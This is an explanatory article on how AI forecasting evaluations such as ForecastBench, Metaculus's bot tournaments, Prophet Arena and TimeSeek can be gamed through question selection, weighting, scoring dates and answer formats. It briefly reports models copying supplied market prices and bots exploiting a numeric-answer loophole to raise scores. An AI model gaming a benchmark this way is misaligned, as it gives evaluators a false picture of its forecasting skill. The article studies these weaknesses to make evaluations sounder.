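# How AI forecasting evaluations can be gamed even when the questions are still unresolved

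## What testing on unresolved questions prevents, and what it leaves open

An AI forecaster is a computer program that assigns probabilities to future events, such as a 30% chance that a parliament passes a certain bill by June. Most current ones run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. To test a forecaster, an evaluator gives it a set of questions, waits for the outcomes and compares them with the forecasts. Several public leaderboards do this continuously, and people have begun to rely on the results. Alexander (2026) wrote in November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. But the margins are small. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that a team of professional forecasters led a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, far too little to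 distinguish from chance. With gaps that small, anything that raises a score slightly without improving the forecasts can determine who ranks first.

### Questions, prices and scores

Most of these tests use binary (yes-or-no) questions. One example, from the forecasting platform Metaculus' 2026 report *FutureEval Spring Results*, is "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" Each question comes with written criteria for what counts as a yes. A question resolves when someone applies those criteria and records the outcome; the Anthropic question resolved yes. A forecast is a probability of yes, from 0 to 100%.

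Humans also forecast many of the same questions, some of them through prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. Traders can expect to profit by buying when they think yes is more likely than the price implies and selling when they think it is less likely, so the price tends to settle near their collective estimate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a price of 80 cents as a probability of 80%, after a slight correction for trading fees. Other platforms collect individual probabilities without any trading and publish an aggregate, called the crowd forecast. For instance, the RAND Forecasting Initiative showed a crowd forecast of 3% on whether Sudan's Rapid Support Forces would retake Khartoum by 31 March 2026.

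Evaluators mostly judge forecasts with two scores, the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Evaluators average it over all questions, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

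| Forecast of yes | Outcome | Brier score | Log score (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | yes | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 70% | no | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 95% | yes | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
| 95% | no | 0.9025 | −3.00 |

Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, whatever happens. Raising a forecast from 70% to 95% improves the score a little if the answer is yes and worsens it a lot if the answer is no. Brier and log scores diverge for extreme forecasts. A failed forecast of 99.9% gets a Brier score of 0.998, which is not much worse than a failed 95%, and the worst possible score is 1. The same forecast gets a log score of −6.9, and a failed forecast of 100% gets minus infinity.

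Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be the true probability of yes and p the stated one:

Expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only p, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. Suppose the true chance is 70%. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 95% to look decisive gives 0.2725. (For the log score, the expected value q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) also peaks at p = q.)

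Propriety guarantees only that honest forecasts get the best average score on a question the forecaster has to answer. It doesn't cover cases where forecasters pick their questions or where only first place earns a prize. Because of the leftover term q(1 − q), even an honest forecaster who knows the true odds expects a Brier score of 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, so a Brier score means little unless readers know which questions went into it.

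### How answers leak, and how unresolved questions stop it

Because waiting for outcomes is slow, researchers often run backtests, in which they ask a program questions that have already resolved and try to limit it to information from before a chosen date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways the answers can leak. A model's training data may include events after its stated cutoff. Date filters on search engines fail because site owners update old pages. For example, a search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the prize, which was announced in October. The selection of questions can also reveal the answer. One dataset kept only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before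 2036?" That question could not have resolved to no so early, so the answer had to be yes. At least 3.8% of the dataset had the same flaw. Testing on unresolved questions prevents these leaks because there is no answer yet for a model to memorise or a search engine to return, and nobody can select questions based on their outcomes.

That advantage explains why people are suspicious of claims from backtests. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, lists a system with a Brier score of 0.108 on two rounds of questions that had already resolved, compared with 0.111 for the median of superforecasters (people who had proved highly accurate in earlier tournaments). The review does not treat this result as conclusive and recommends live tests.

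### From "leak-proof" to "hard to game"

Some claims about the advantage of live tests are stronger than others. Metaculus calls forecasting "guaranteed leak-proof", and Epoch AI, which republishes scores from the benchmark ForecastBench, says that the benchmark carries no risk of training contamination. Both claims are about memorised or leaked answers, and both are fair. Other claims go further. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, introduced a new version of ForecastBench in October 2025 on behalf of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, and described forecasting as "Future-only, hard to game". The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* quotes an OpenAI research head as saying that another benchmark, Prophet Arena, "can't be hacked".

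An evaluation with no leaks can still be gamed. In the second half of their paper, Paleka and colleagues assume a sound, leak-free evaluation and ask whether a good score would then show skill at forecasting. They give four reasons for doubt. First, a program can find human forecasts of the same question and repeat them. Second, it can gamble. In September 2024, many questions about 2025 depended on who would win the US presidential election, so a program that treated one candidate's victory as certain had roughly an even chance of an outstanding score, and a better chance of topping a leaderboard than a program that forecast honestly. Third, the questions may over-represent topics that users of forecasting platforms enjoy, such as sport and cryptocurrency. Fourth, common scores weight kinds of skill unequally, so a small gain on near coin tosses can count for more than perfect foresight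 about rare events.

Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that any of this inflated a published result. They argue that it could have, and that such exploitation is "not necessarily adversarial", since it can happen when developers are only trying to improve their scores. There is already evidence for one of the four points. The post that called forecasting hard to game also reported that several models simply copied the market prices they were given.

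From here on, "gaming" means any way of raising a score without making better predictions, whether deliberate or not. It includes studying the scoring rule for loopholes, but also picking the luckiest of two hundred honest entries and calling it the best forecaster.

### How three live benchmarks work

ForecastBench runs a round every two weeks, on a timetable described in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. Ten days before forecasts are due, the system samples 500 questions from its bank. It publishes them at midnight UTC on the due date, and entrants have until the end of that day to upload their answers. Outcomes start to come in after 14 days, and a new entrant joins the main leaderboard after 50 days.

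Half of the 500 questions are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In the round of 28 September 2025, one asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other 250 are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and regularly updated data, which consist of economic series, share prices, counts of riots and battles, and records on Wikipedia. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later.

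Market questions and dataset questions each make up half of the overall score, however many of each have resolved. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that the superforecasters' score in August 2026 was based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions. Each market question therefore counted about nine times as much as each dataset question.

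For each market question, entrants on the main leaderboard receive the market price (or the crowd forecast, on platforms without trading) from the day the system created the question set, about ten days before the deadline. A program can therefore submit a respectable answer without doing any forecasting of its own.

ForecastBench has three boards, and the meaning of a headline result depends on which one it cites. The main one, the tournament board, covers both market and dataset questions and lets developers add search tools, extra training or combinations of models. The preliminary board covers only dataset questions and gives early results once at least 225 of them have resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objected to citing this board as proof that AI has caught up with superforecasters, because it omits the market questions, where superforecasters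 had their widest lead. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its point about coverage is right. The baseline board ranks models that have no added tools and are not shown the market price. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline board.

Since March 2026 the leaderboards have reported the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, after a correction for each question's difficulty. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 50%, and a perfect forecaster scores 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* notes that the conversion doesn't change the ranking. These rules were in place as of August 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced three changes for autumn 2026: a new round of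 superforecaster predictions, updated dataset questions, and quantile questions, which ask for points on a probability distribution instead of the probability of a yes.

In one part of its FutureEval programme, Metaculus runs the major models with a fixed, simple prompt on most of its open questions. In another, outside developers enter their own programs ("bots") in a tournament held every four months with $50,000 in prizes, and in a smaller contest every two weeks. Metaculus staff write or curate the questions, and some require a number or a choice among several options. The main measure is the peer score, which compares a forecaster's log score with other forecasters' scores on the same question, so that zero means average. In the spring 2026 tournament, according to Metaculus, each question stayed open to the bots for an hour and a half. Ten professional forecasters answered a third of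 the questions in a private tournament, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots could not copy them.

Prophet Arena, from the University of Chicago, takes its questions from live prediction markets and adds 20 events a day. An event such as a basketball championship contains a separate yes-or-no market for each team, and the 1,367 events that Yang and colleagues analysed contained 72,136 markets. A single search program gathers news on each event, and every model receives that news and the latest market prices. Differences between models should therefore reflect how they reason rather than how well they search. Models forecast several times before an event resolves, and the organisers also score the market price as a forecaster. Prophet Arena's *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* gives the Brier score as the default measure and the returns from simulated bets as a complement.

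### Where gaming can enter

Developers can game a forecasting tournament without leaked answers, as some did in FutureEval's spring tournament. On numeric questions, a bot submits a probability curve over the possible values. Some of those questions could only have whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. Some developers had their bots put all the probability on the whole numbers and none in between, which raised their scores without improving their predictions of the answer. Humans, who draw their curves by hand on a web page, could not easily do the same. Metaculus converts such questions to a whole-number format when it discovers the trick.

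A bot's score can also be inflated unintentionally. Metaculus's software rejects a numeric forecast that puts almost no probability inside the question's range, because the forecast would score extremely badly. The bot then avoids the penalty for its worst mistakes, so its average score is better than it should be.

Every question in that tournament was unresolved when the bots answered it. The openings lay in the answer format and in the handling of bad entries, and an evaluation has others at almost every step:

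- Choosing the questions. A set full of near-certainties gives everyone a good Brier score, and a set on one topic favours whoever specialises in it.
- Setting the dates. A later forecast can draw on more news. Scoring early also distorts the sample, because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can usually resolve yes ahead of time but seldom no.
- Dealing with unanswered questions, where an entrant may gain by skipping the hard ones.
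- Choosing the scoring rule, and the format in which forecasters give their answers.
- Deciding what entrants may see. Once a market price is in view, a copy of it can pass for a forecast.
- Giving credit for accuracy that the market price already supplied, when the aim is to find out what the forecaster added.
- Ranking the entrants. The more there are, the more luck the winner is likely to have had.
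- Comparing AI with humans who answered other questions, at another time or with other information. ForecastBench's superforecasters gave their answers on a single occasion, in July 2024.

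## Choosing the questions

Whoever runs a forecasting evaluation decides where the questions come from, which ones to discard, how to word them, how much weight each group of questions gets, and which results to publish. Any of these decisions can change which forecaster wins, even if every forecast stays the same.

### Where the questions come from

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark's question bank, which had nine sources: four forecasting platforms and five databases. Paleka and colleagues used the bank's breakdown by topic to show that it was lopsided. Of its 6,402 questions, 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest.

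| Source | Questions in the bank | Largest topic |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 3,220 | Security and defence (3,220) |
| Polymarket | 914 | Sport (468) |
| Metaculus | 722 | Science and technology (172) |
| Yahoo! Finance | 509 | Economics and business (509) |
| Wikipedia | 428 | Health and biology (215) |
| Manifold | 372 | Other (151) |
| FRED (economic series) | 166 | Economics and business (166) |
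| DBnomics | 52 | Environment and energy (52) |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 19 | Other (6) |

About half the questions in a test drawn at random from this bank would be about riots, battles and similar events. Karger and colleagues avoided that by taking an equal number of questions from each source and spreading them as evenly as they could over the topics within it. That cuts ACLED's share of a round to roughly a ninth, so its weight in the score doesn't depend on its having 3,220 questions in the bank. But equal shares are also a choice, which means trying to take as many questions from RAND's 19 as from ACLED's 3,220, and as many from Polymarket's three on health as from its 468 on sport.

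Market and dataset questions also overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* (July 2026) that some market questions are really dataset questions. One example was "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?", which forecasters can largely answer from climate records. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) instead objected to questions about chess ratings in ForecastBench and podcast rankings in Metaculus's bot tournaments, which they said do not matter for policy or the economy. Good Judgment prefers to take topics from decision-makers, who are also its customers.

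### What filters leave out

Most evaluators rightly discard some of the questions their sources supply. On Manifold, for example, anyone can ask anything, including "Will I lift weights today?" ForecastBench therefore selects heavily traded market questions and uses a language model to remove poor ones. Paleka and colleagues found that more than half the questions resolving on Manifold each month in late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. A filter on the number of forecasters removes questions like the one about lifting weights, but also many sound questions that attracted little interest, especially those that resolved quickly.

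Language models can also write the questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) did this in autumn 2025 for *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They used language models with web access to turn 2,000 news articles and 500 notes on the revenue prospects of large US companies into 14,073 questions due to resolve by the end of the year. Other models then graded the questions, and the researchers kept only those rated "great" for quality, "great" for clarity and "very certainly" resolvable by an automated web search. Removing duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine of the original questions.

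The resulting set of questions is respectable, but each stage affected which questions were included. Generating questions from news articles produced 121 on diplomacy over Gaza and 61 on Iran's nuclear programme, but comparatively few on science and technology. The resolvability filter favours outcomes that a program can look up. Bosse and colleagues note that current programs struggle with search forms and long PDF documents, so events recorded only there are more likely to be excluded. They also found that when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out a newly announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always no, because large institutions are slow. Overall, 70.6% of the questions resolved no.

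A developer who knows how often a set's questions tend to resolve yes can use that to improve a model's score. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave yes an average probability of between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved yes. Subtracting the excess from every forecast (and setting any negative result to zero) would improve a model's Brier score by at least the square of the excess, which here is between 0.006 and 0.016. For comparison, the scores of GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5 Mini, differed by 0.006. The correction requires knowing how the question writers work, but nothing about the events themselves. It might also work on Metaculus, where about 30% of yes-or-no questions resolve yes, but it would worsen scores on a set where yes is more common.

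A question's wording can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues measured how much by training a small language model from 2021 to guess outcomes from the question text alone. It was right on 55% of Metaculus questions and 59% of Manifold questions, where random guessing would get 50%. On a multiple-choice set that other researchers had generated from news articles after the event, it picked the right one of four options up to 80% of the time. An evaluator could run the same test on past rounds of a live benchmark.

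### Fixed templates

ForecastBench's dataset questions are far more regular than anything on Metaculus. According to Paleka and colleagues, nine forms covered all of them:

- ACLED questions ask whether a country will have more events of some kind, such as riots, over 30 days than its average for the past year, or more than ten times as many.
- DBnomics questions ask whether a French weather station will be warmer on one date than on another.
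- FRED questions ask whether an economic series will have risen, and Yahoo! Finance questions ask the same about a share price.
- Wikipedia questions take four forms, on vaccines, chess rankings, chess ratings and swimming records.

Good Judgment argues that developers now know what kinds of question will be asked and which sources will resolve them, and so have every incentive to "teach to the test". The superforecasters answered these questions in 2024 without having prepared for them. A developer in 2026 can download earlier rounds with their outcomes, calculate how often each type of question resolves yes, fit a statistical model to each data series and send only the market questions to a language model. Some dataset questions need little more than such statistics. Alur and colleagues describe a model that was asked whether an index of US corporate bonds would be higher in a month. The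 model estimated that the index had risen in about 61% of past months and answered 60%.

Karger and colleagues hoped that spreading the questions over sources and topics would stop developers from tuning to one kind of question. But with only nine question forms, a developer can tune to all of them. Whether that is gaming depends on what people conclude from the score. A system that forecasts riots well from ACLED data has a useful skill, but that skill is weak evidence of whether it can forecast a coup or a court ruling.

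Good Judgment names no entrant that has tuned its system to the question templates. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on its board of dataset questions, up from only one until very recently. Either tuning or better models would produce that result. The institute planned to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026. If the new questions use new templates, systems that have merely learned the old ones should lose ground, which would help show which explanation is right.

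Bosse and colleagues would leave the share-price questions out of a good set, because no forecaster can be expected to beat an efficient market consistently. If they're right, such questions mostly add luck to the ranking.

### How much each group counts

Suppose system A has a Brier score of 0.15 on dataset questions and 0.08 on market questions, and system B has 0.17 and 0.05. The scores are invented, but the last column of the table uses the superforecasters' real counts of 521 dataset and 57 market questions.

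| System | Dataset questions | Market questions | Each type counts half | Each question counts the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.115 | **0.143** |
| B | 0.17 | 0.05 | **0.110** | 0.158 |

B wins if each question type gets half the weight, as on ForecastBench, and A wins if every question gets the same weight. The two systems tie when dataset questions carry 60% of the weight.

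The ranking also depended on how question types were weighted in the results that Karger and colleagues published in 2024. With dataset and market questions each counting for half the score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 0.123 and Gemini 1.5 Pro fourth with 0.134 (lower is better). But Gemini did better on dataset questions (0.162 against 0.169), which made up 5,492 of the 6,389 forecasts. If every forecast had counted equally, Gemini would have ranked first among the ten leading entries, with 0.154 to Claude's 0.156. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues again found a split, with OpenAI's o3 the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 the best on market questions.

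Neither weighting is the correct one. Counting every question equally lets the type that software can produce in bulk decide the result. Giving market questions half the weight prevents that, but then a handful of them can decide it. Suppose B gave 10% to an event that didn't happen, and A gave it 50%. If the event had happened, A's score would have stayed the same, but B's Brier score on that question would have risen from 0.01 to 0.81. With 57 market questions sharing half the weight, that would have raised B's overall score by 0.007, which is more than its lead over A.

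### Publishing part of the results

People who cite a benchmark can pick results from a subset of its questions, even when the organisers publish the full results. Some did this with ForecastBench's preliminary board, which leaves out market questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that board, but only one did by April, after more questions had resolved.

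A subset can also favour the other side. ForecastBench originally also asked models about pairs of events, such as how likely both were to happen. Superforecasters didn't answer those. On single questions, they led the best model by 0.026. Karger and colleagues filled in the superforecasters' answers on pairs by treating the two events as independent, and with pairs included the lead grew to 0.054.

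Results by topic give a developer still more to choose from. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested ten models on 150 markets from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, with 30 markets in each of five topics. The models could search the web but did not receive the market price, and they forecast at five points in each market's life. Lee and colleagues compared them with the market using the Brier skill score:

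Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score)

A positive score means the model beat the market. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the ten models, scored −0.07 overall. It scored +0.29 on sport and +0.16 on macroeconomics, but −0.38 on politics and −0.61 on financial markets. Someone who reported only the sports results could truthfully say that the model beat the market. Each topic had only 30 markets, and the scores have no confidence intervals, so some of these differences may be luck.

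### How sure the market already is

The same models differed even more when Lee and colleagues sorted the forecasts by market price.

| Market price | Forecasts per model | Claude's skill score | Models that beat the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 254 | −0.69 | 0 of 10 |
| 10–30% or 70–90% | 267 | −0.19 | 0 of 10 |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 100 | +0.07 | 2 of 10 |
| 40–60% | 129 | +0.30 | 7 of 10 |

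When Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 percentage points, it won 81% of the time on toss-ups (bottom row) and 20% of the time on near-certainties (top row).

Part of this pattern arises because the skill score divides by the market's Brier score, which magnifies errors when the market is nearly certain. Suppose a model's forecast is 17 points too high and the market price is exactly right. If the true chance is 3%, the expected Brier scores are 0.058 for the model and 0.029 for the market, which gives a skill score of about −1. If the true chance is 50%, the same error gives 0.279 against 0.25, and a skill score of −0.12. The division can't produce a positive skill score when the model does worse than the market, so the positive scores on toss-ups need another explanation. The models may have used information that the price didn't yet reflect, particularly early in a market's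 life, when they also did best.

Dominus found the same tendency on ForecastBench using differences in Brier score, which avoid the problem with division. Across 423,396 forecasts, the average entrant did best relative to the market where the price was closest to 50%. The gap between the most and least certain groups was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or were too close to it to call, the gap was only 0.013.

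Weak entrants probably look best on toss-ups partly because their forecasts are too timid. Alur and colleagues observed that language models drift towards 50%, answering 60% when the evidence supports 85%. This habit barely affects a model's score when the market price is already near 50%, but worsens it a lot when the price is 2% and the market is right.

An evaluator can make the same forecaster look better or worse by changing how many uncertain questions are in the set. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Those questions identify entrants who hedge or blunder, but they do little to separate good ones, who will all give similar answers, such as 2% or 3%. Dominus checked whether the mix had helped the superforecasters, whose 57 questions differ from everyone else's, and found that it hadn't. Adjusting for the mix changed their margin by 0.0006,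 slightly in their favour.

The choice of questions can change whether a forecasting system beats the market. Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster, a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that combines the forecasts of several language-model agents that search the news. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system beat the market, with a Brier score of 0.075 against 0.097 (lower is better). They then built a second set, MarketLiquid, from markets on politics, economics and technology that had been open for at least a week and had at least 5,000 contracts traded. On that set, the system did worse than the market, scoring 0.126 against 0.111.

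Publishing either result alone would have misled readers. The most likely reason for the reversal is that heavily traded prices are harder to beat. ForecastBench's market questions include some from Manifold, where people bet play money, and from Metaculus, where nobody trades. Having the price in its prompt doesn't explain the system's win on ForecastBench, since it also beat the market without the price, scoring 0.085. But 76 questions is a small sample, and both tests were backtests. In a live test with the same filters as MarketLiquid, the system scored 0.100 on the 64 markets that closed in time, and the market scored 0.111. That sample is too small to tell which was better, but the result does little to confirm the system's loss on MarketLiquid.

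### Checks on the question set

The simplest protection is to fix the sampling rule before anyone forecasts. The rule should state the sources, the filters, the number of questions from each source, the weights and the groups for which the organisers will report separate results. ForecastBench does much of this by drawing questions at random and publishing its code. Question templates, however, should not be published in advance, because developers can then tune their systems to them. An evaluator can commit to a rule for replacing templates without revealing the next ones.

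Separate results for each group (or stratum) also guard against a subtler mistake. Analysts often split a Brier score into parts, as Bosse and colleagues did:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and uncertainty depends only on how often the answer is yes. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warned that such decompositions suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and don't carry over easily to tournaments with mixed topics and unequal weights.

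Suppose half the questions in a set come from a template that resolves yes 95% of the time, and half from one that resolves yes 5% of the time. A program looks up each question's template and answers 95% or 5% accordingly. Over the whole set, uncertainty is 0.25, calibration error is zero and refinement is 0.2025, so the program gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0475 and appears to be very good at telling events apart. Within each template, its refinement is zero because it gives every question the same answer.

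Finally, a large number of questions may contain much less evidence than it seems to. MarketLiquid has 1,610 questions, but they come from 322 markets, each of which Alur and colleagues used at five different dates. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

effective size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of questions, m is the number per market and ρ is the correlation between results from the same market. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,610 questions are worth about 537 independent ones, and if ρ is 1 they are worth 322. Alur and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.057 for the system's loss to the market by resampling the questions one at a time, as if all 1,610 were independent. The real evidence for that loss is therefore weaker than the number suggests. Resampling whole markets would fix this. The same goes for TimeSeek's five forecasts per market and for ForecastBench's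 dataset questions, which ask for up to eight forecasts that differ only in their date. It wouldn't fix correlation between markets, such as several that all depend on one decision about tariffs, so those need to be resampled together as well.

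## Setting time horizons and scoring before every question resolves

Evaluators also choose when to publish scores and how long the horizon is, meaning the time between a forecast and the date its question resolves. Long horizons delay results, so most evaluations rely on short ones, and some publish rankings while many questions are still open. Either choice can raise a score without any improvement in forecasting.

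### What short questions measure

In July 2024 ForecastBench asked whether the chess player Sarasadat Khademalsharieh's rating would rise by at least 1%. Entrants were given her current rating, 2,489. As with every dataset question, they had to forecast the answer for eight dates, which were 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years away. The world chess federation publishes new ratings only once a month, and the next list was due after the earliest date, 28 July. Anyone who knew the publication schedule could therefore work out that the answer for that date was almost certainly no. A forecast for 2034 requires judging how a professional player's results change over a decade.

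Change is rare over a short period, even where it is possible. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening each day. One forecaster knows the odds, and another answers 1% to every question because nothing ever seems to change.

| Horizon | Chance of the event | Expected Brier score, knowing the odds | Expected Brier score, always 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.7% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| One year | 31% | 0.21 | 0.30 |

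Over a week the two are practically tied. Over a year the second forecaster does worse than someone who always answers 50%.

Short questions also favour whoever finds the news fastest. In TimeSeek, Lee and colleagues ran their ten models with and without web search, which shows how much searching added at each of the five points in a market's life. The skill scores below are for models with web search, and a positive score again means the model beat the market.

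| Point in the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5's skill score | Models that beat the market | Average gain from web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.17 | 4 of 10 | 0.06 |
| 25% | +0.06 | 1 of 10 | 0.20 |
| 50% | −0.14 | 0 of 10 | 0.23 |
| 75% | −0.17 | 0 of 10 | 0.34 |
| Just before closing | −0.83 | 0 of 10 | 1.18 |

Searching helped little at the opening and a great deal just before the close, when the news may already contain the answer. The skill score's formula exaggerates the figures in the bottom row because the market is usually nearly certain by then. TimeSeek also relied on date-limited searches, which can leak later information.

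But the models fell behind the market as it aged. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few traders, so a model has more to add. Yang and colleagues also found that models on Prophet Arena took in new information more slowly than markets as resolution approached. Yang's team excluded forecasts made too close to resolution from scoring, which probably helped the models in that comparison. An evaluator can make the same model look better or worse against the market by choosing when to ask for its forecasts.

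### Evidence from longer horizons

TimeSeek's stages don't correspond to fixed time horizons because its markets lasted between 2 and 337 days. A forecast made just after opening could come two days or eleven months before the market ended. There is little direct evidence on whether skill at ten days carries over to a year. Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to measure short-, medium- and long-term skill, but their main results in 2024 averaged forecasts for 7, 30, 90 and 180 days together.

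Human forecasters have longer records. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists log their predictions.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
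| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

People seem to have forecast the distant future better than the near future. The post's most plausible explanation is that the questions differed, and the long-range ones may have been easier to begin with, even though any one question tends to get easier as its date approaches. The last two columns support this. The gap between them barely changes, from 0.024 to 0.022, so nearly all the improvement came from forecasters giving more extreme probabilities on the long-range questions.

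Comparisons of accuracy across time horizons can mislead unless every horizon uses the same questions. ForecastBench uses the same dataset questions at every horizon, so its organizers could publish a fair comparison of one-week and one-year accuracy for any entrant that has participated long enough.

### Questions that resolve early only if the answer is yes

Suppose 100 questions of the form "Will X happen by 31 December?" are asked on 1 January, and each event has a true chance of 30%. If the risk stays the same from month to month, about nine of the events will have happened by the end of March. Those nine questions resolve yes, and the other 91 stay open because nobody can record a no until the year is over. An honest forecaster answered 30% to every question, and a second forecaster answered 90%.

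| Date | Resolved questions | Brier score, always 30% | Brier score, always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 9 yes | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| End of June | 16 yes | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| End of September | 23 yes | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| End of December | 30 yes, 70 no | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Collecting more outcomes before the deadline doesn't help. The number of resolved questions more than doubles between March and September, but the scores are just as misleading in September as in March.

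Correcting for difficulty doesn't help either. ForecastBench estimates a market question's difficulty from the market's Brier score on it. If the market price was also 30%, the market also scored 0.49 on the early questions. After the correction, the honest forecaster looks average, and the one who always said 90% looks far better than average.

Some questions have the opposite bias. Paleka and colleagues give the example of "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", which could resolve no at any time but could not resolve yes before 2026. When questions ask whether something will last, scoring them early favours forecasters who expect it to end.

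The same effect may distort the PredictionBook data. Events happened less often than forecasters expected, especially at long horizons. According to linear fits posted with the analysis, events given a 50% chance happened about 45% of the time at horizons under a year and 32% of the time at horizons over five years. The post suggests that forecasters neglected base rates. But it appears to sort forecasts by time to resolution rather than time to deadline. A ten-year question that resolves yes after six months then counts as short-range, and the long-range group loses many of the events that happened. That would produce some of the gap even if every forecaster were calibrated.

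### Waiting for the whole cohort

The remedy is to score each question on its deadline, even if it resolved earlier. In the example above, nobody would see a score before 31 December. For backtests, Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend keeping only questions whose every possible outcome could be checked by the scoring date. They found that at least 10% of the questions in one dataset broke this rule.

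*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025) followed such a rule by using only platform questions that were both due and resolved between 1 May and 15 August 2024. For its bot tournaments, Metaculus writes questions that resolve within the same four months, so it can wait for all of them to resolve before announcing a winner.

Counting only resolved questions doesn't help evaluate long-range forecasting, since a question about 2030 can't count until 2030. ForecastBench originally avoided this wait by scoring unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast, which favours entrants who copy the crowd.

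### Why early rankings move

An entrant typically takes about ten days to reach the 225 resolved dataset questions needed for ForecastBench's preliminary board. Dataset questions resolve on fixed dates, so yes and no answers arrive together and there is no early-yes bias. But the first two dates are seven and thirty days out, so a score at ten days can include only one-week forecasts, and a new entrant's forecasts all cover the same week.

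Suppose 50 of the 250 dataset questions ask whether a share price will have risen. One model answers 60% to all of them and another answers 50%. If four in five of the shares rise that week, the first model's Brier score across all 250 questions improves by 0.01 relative to the second's. If four in five fall, it worsens by 0.014. Bastani and colleagues reported a gap of 0.02 between superforecasters and the best model in October 2025, so a good or bad week on the stock market could shift one model's score relative to the other's by at least half that gap.

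This helps explain why three of the four Google DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecaster median in March 2026 dropped below it by April. Good Judgment called the March result "noise in a small sample". Models from one company are also likely to make similar errors, so four of them ranking above the median is weaker evidence than four unrelated systems doing so.

July's rankings placed 17 entries above the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute stressed that these rankings were not final, but it expected many of the 17 to stay ahead on dataset questions because its own analysis had found that early results were stable. Luck is a less likely explanation for 17 entries than for four, though again the entries were not all independent, since the top three all came from one company, Torchcast.

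A developer can still announce a good result that may not last. The main leaderboard makes that harder by waiting until 50 days after a model first takes part before listing it. Bastani and colleagues found that it takes about that long to estimate performance reliably. GPT-5, for instance, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October.

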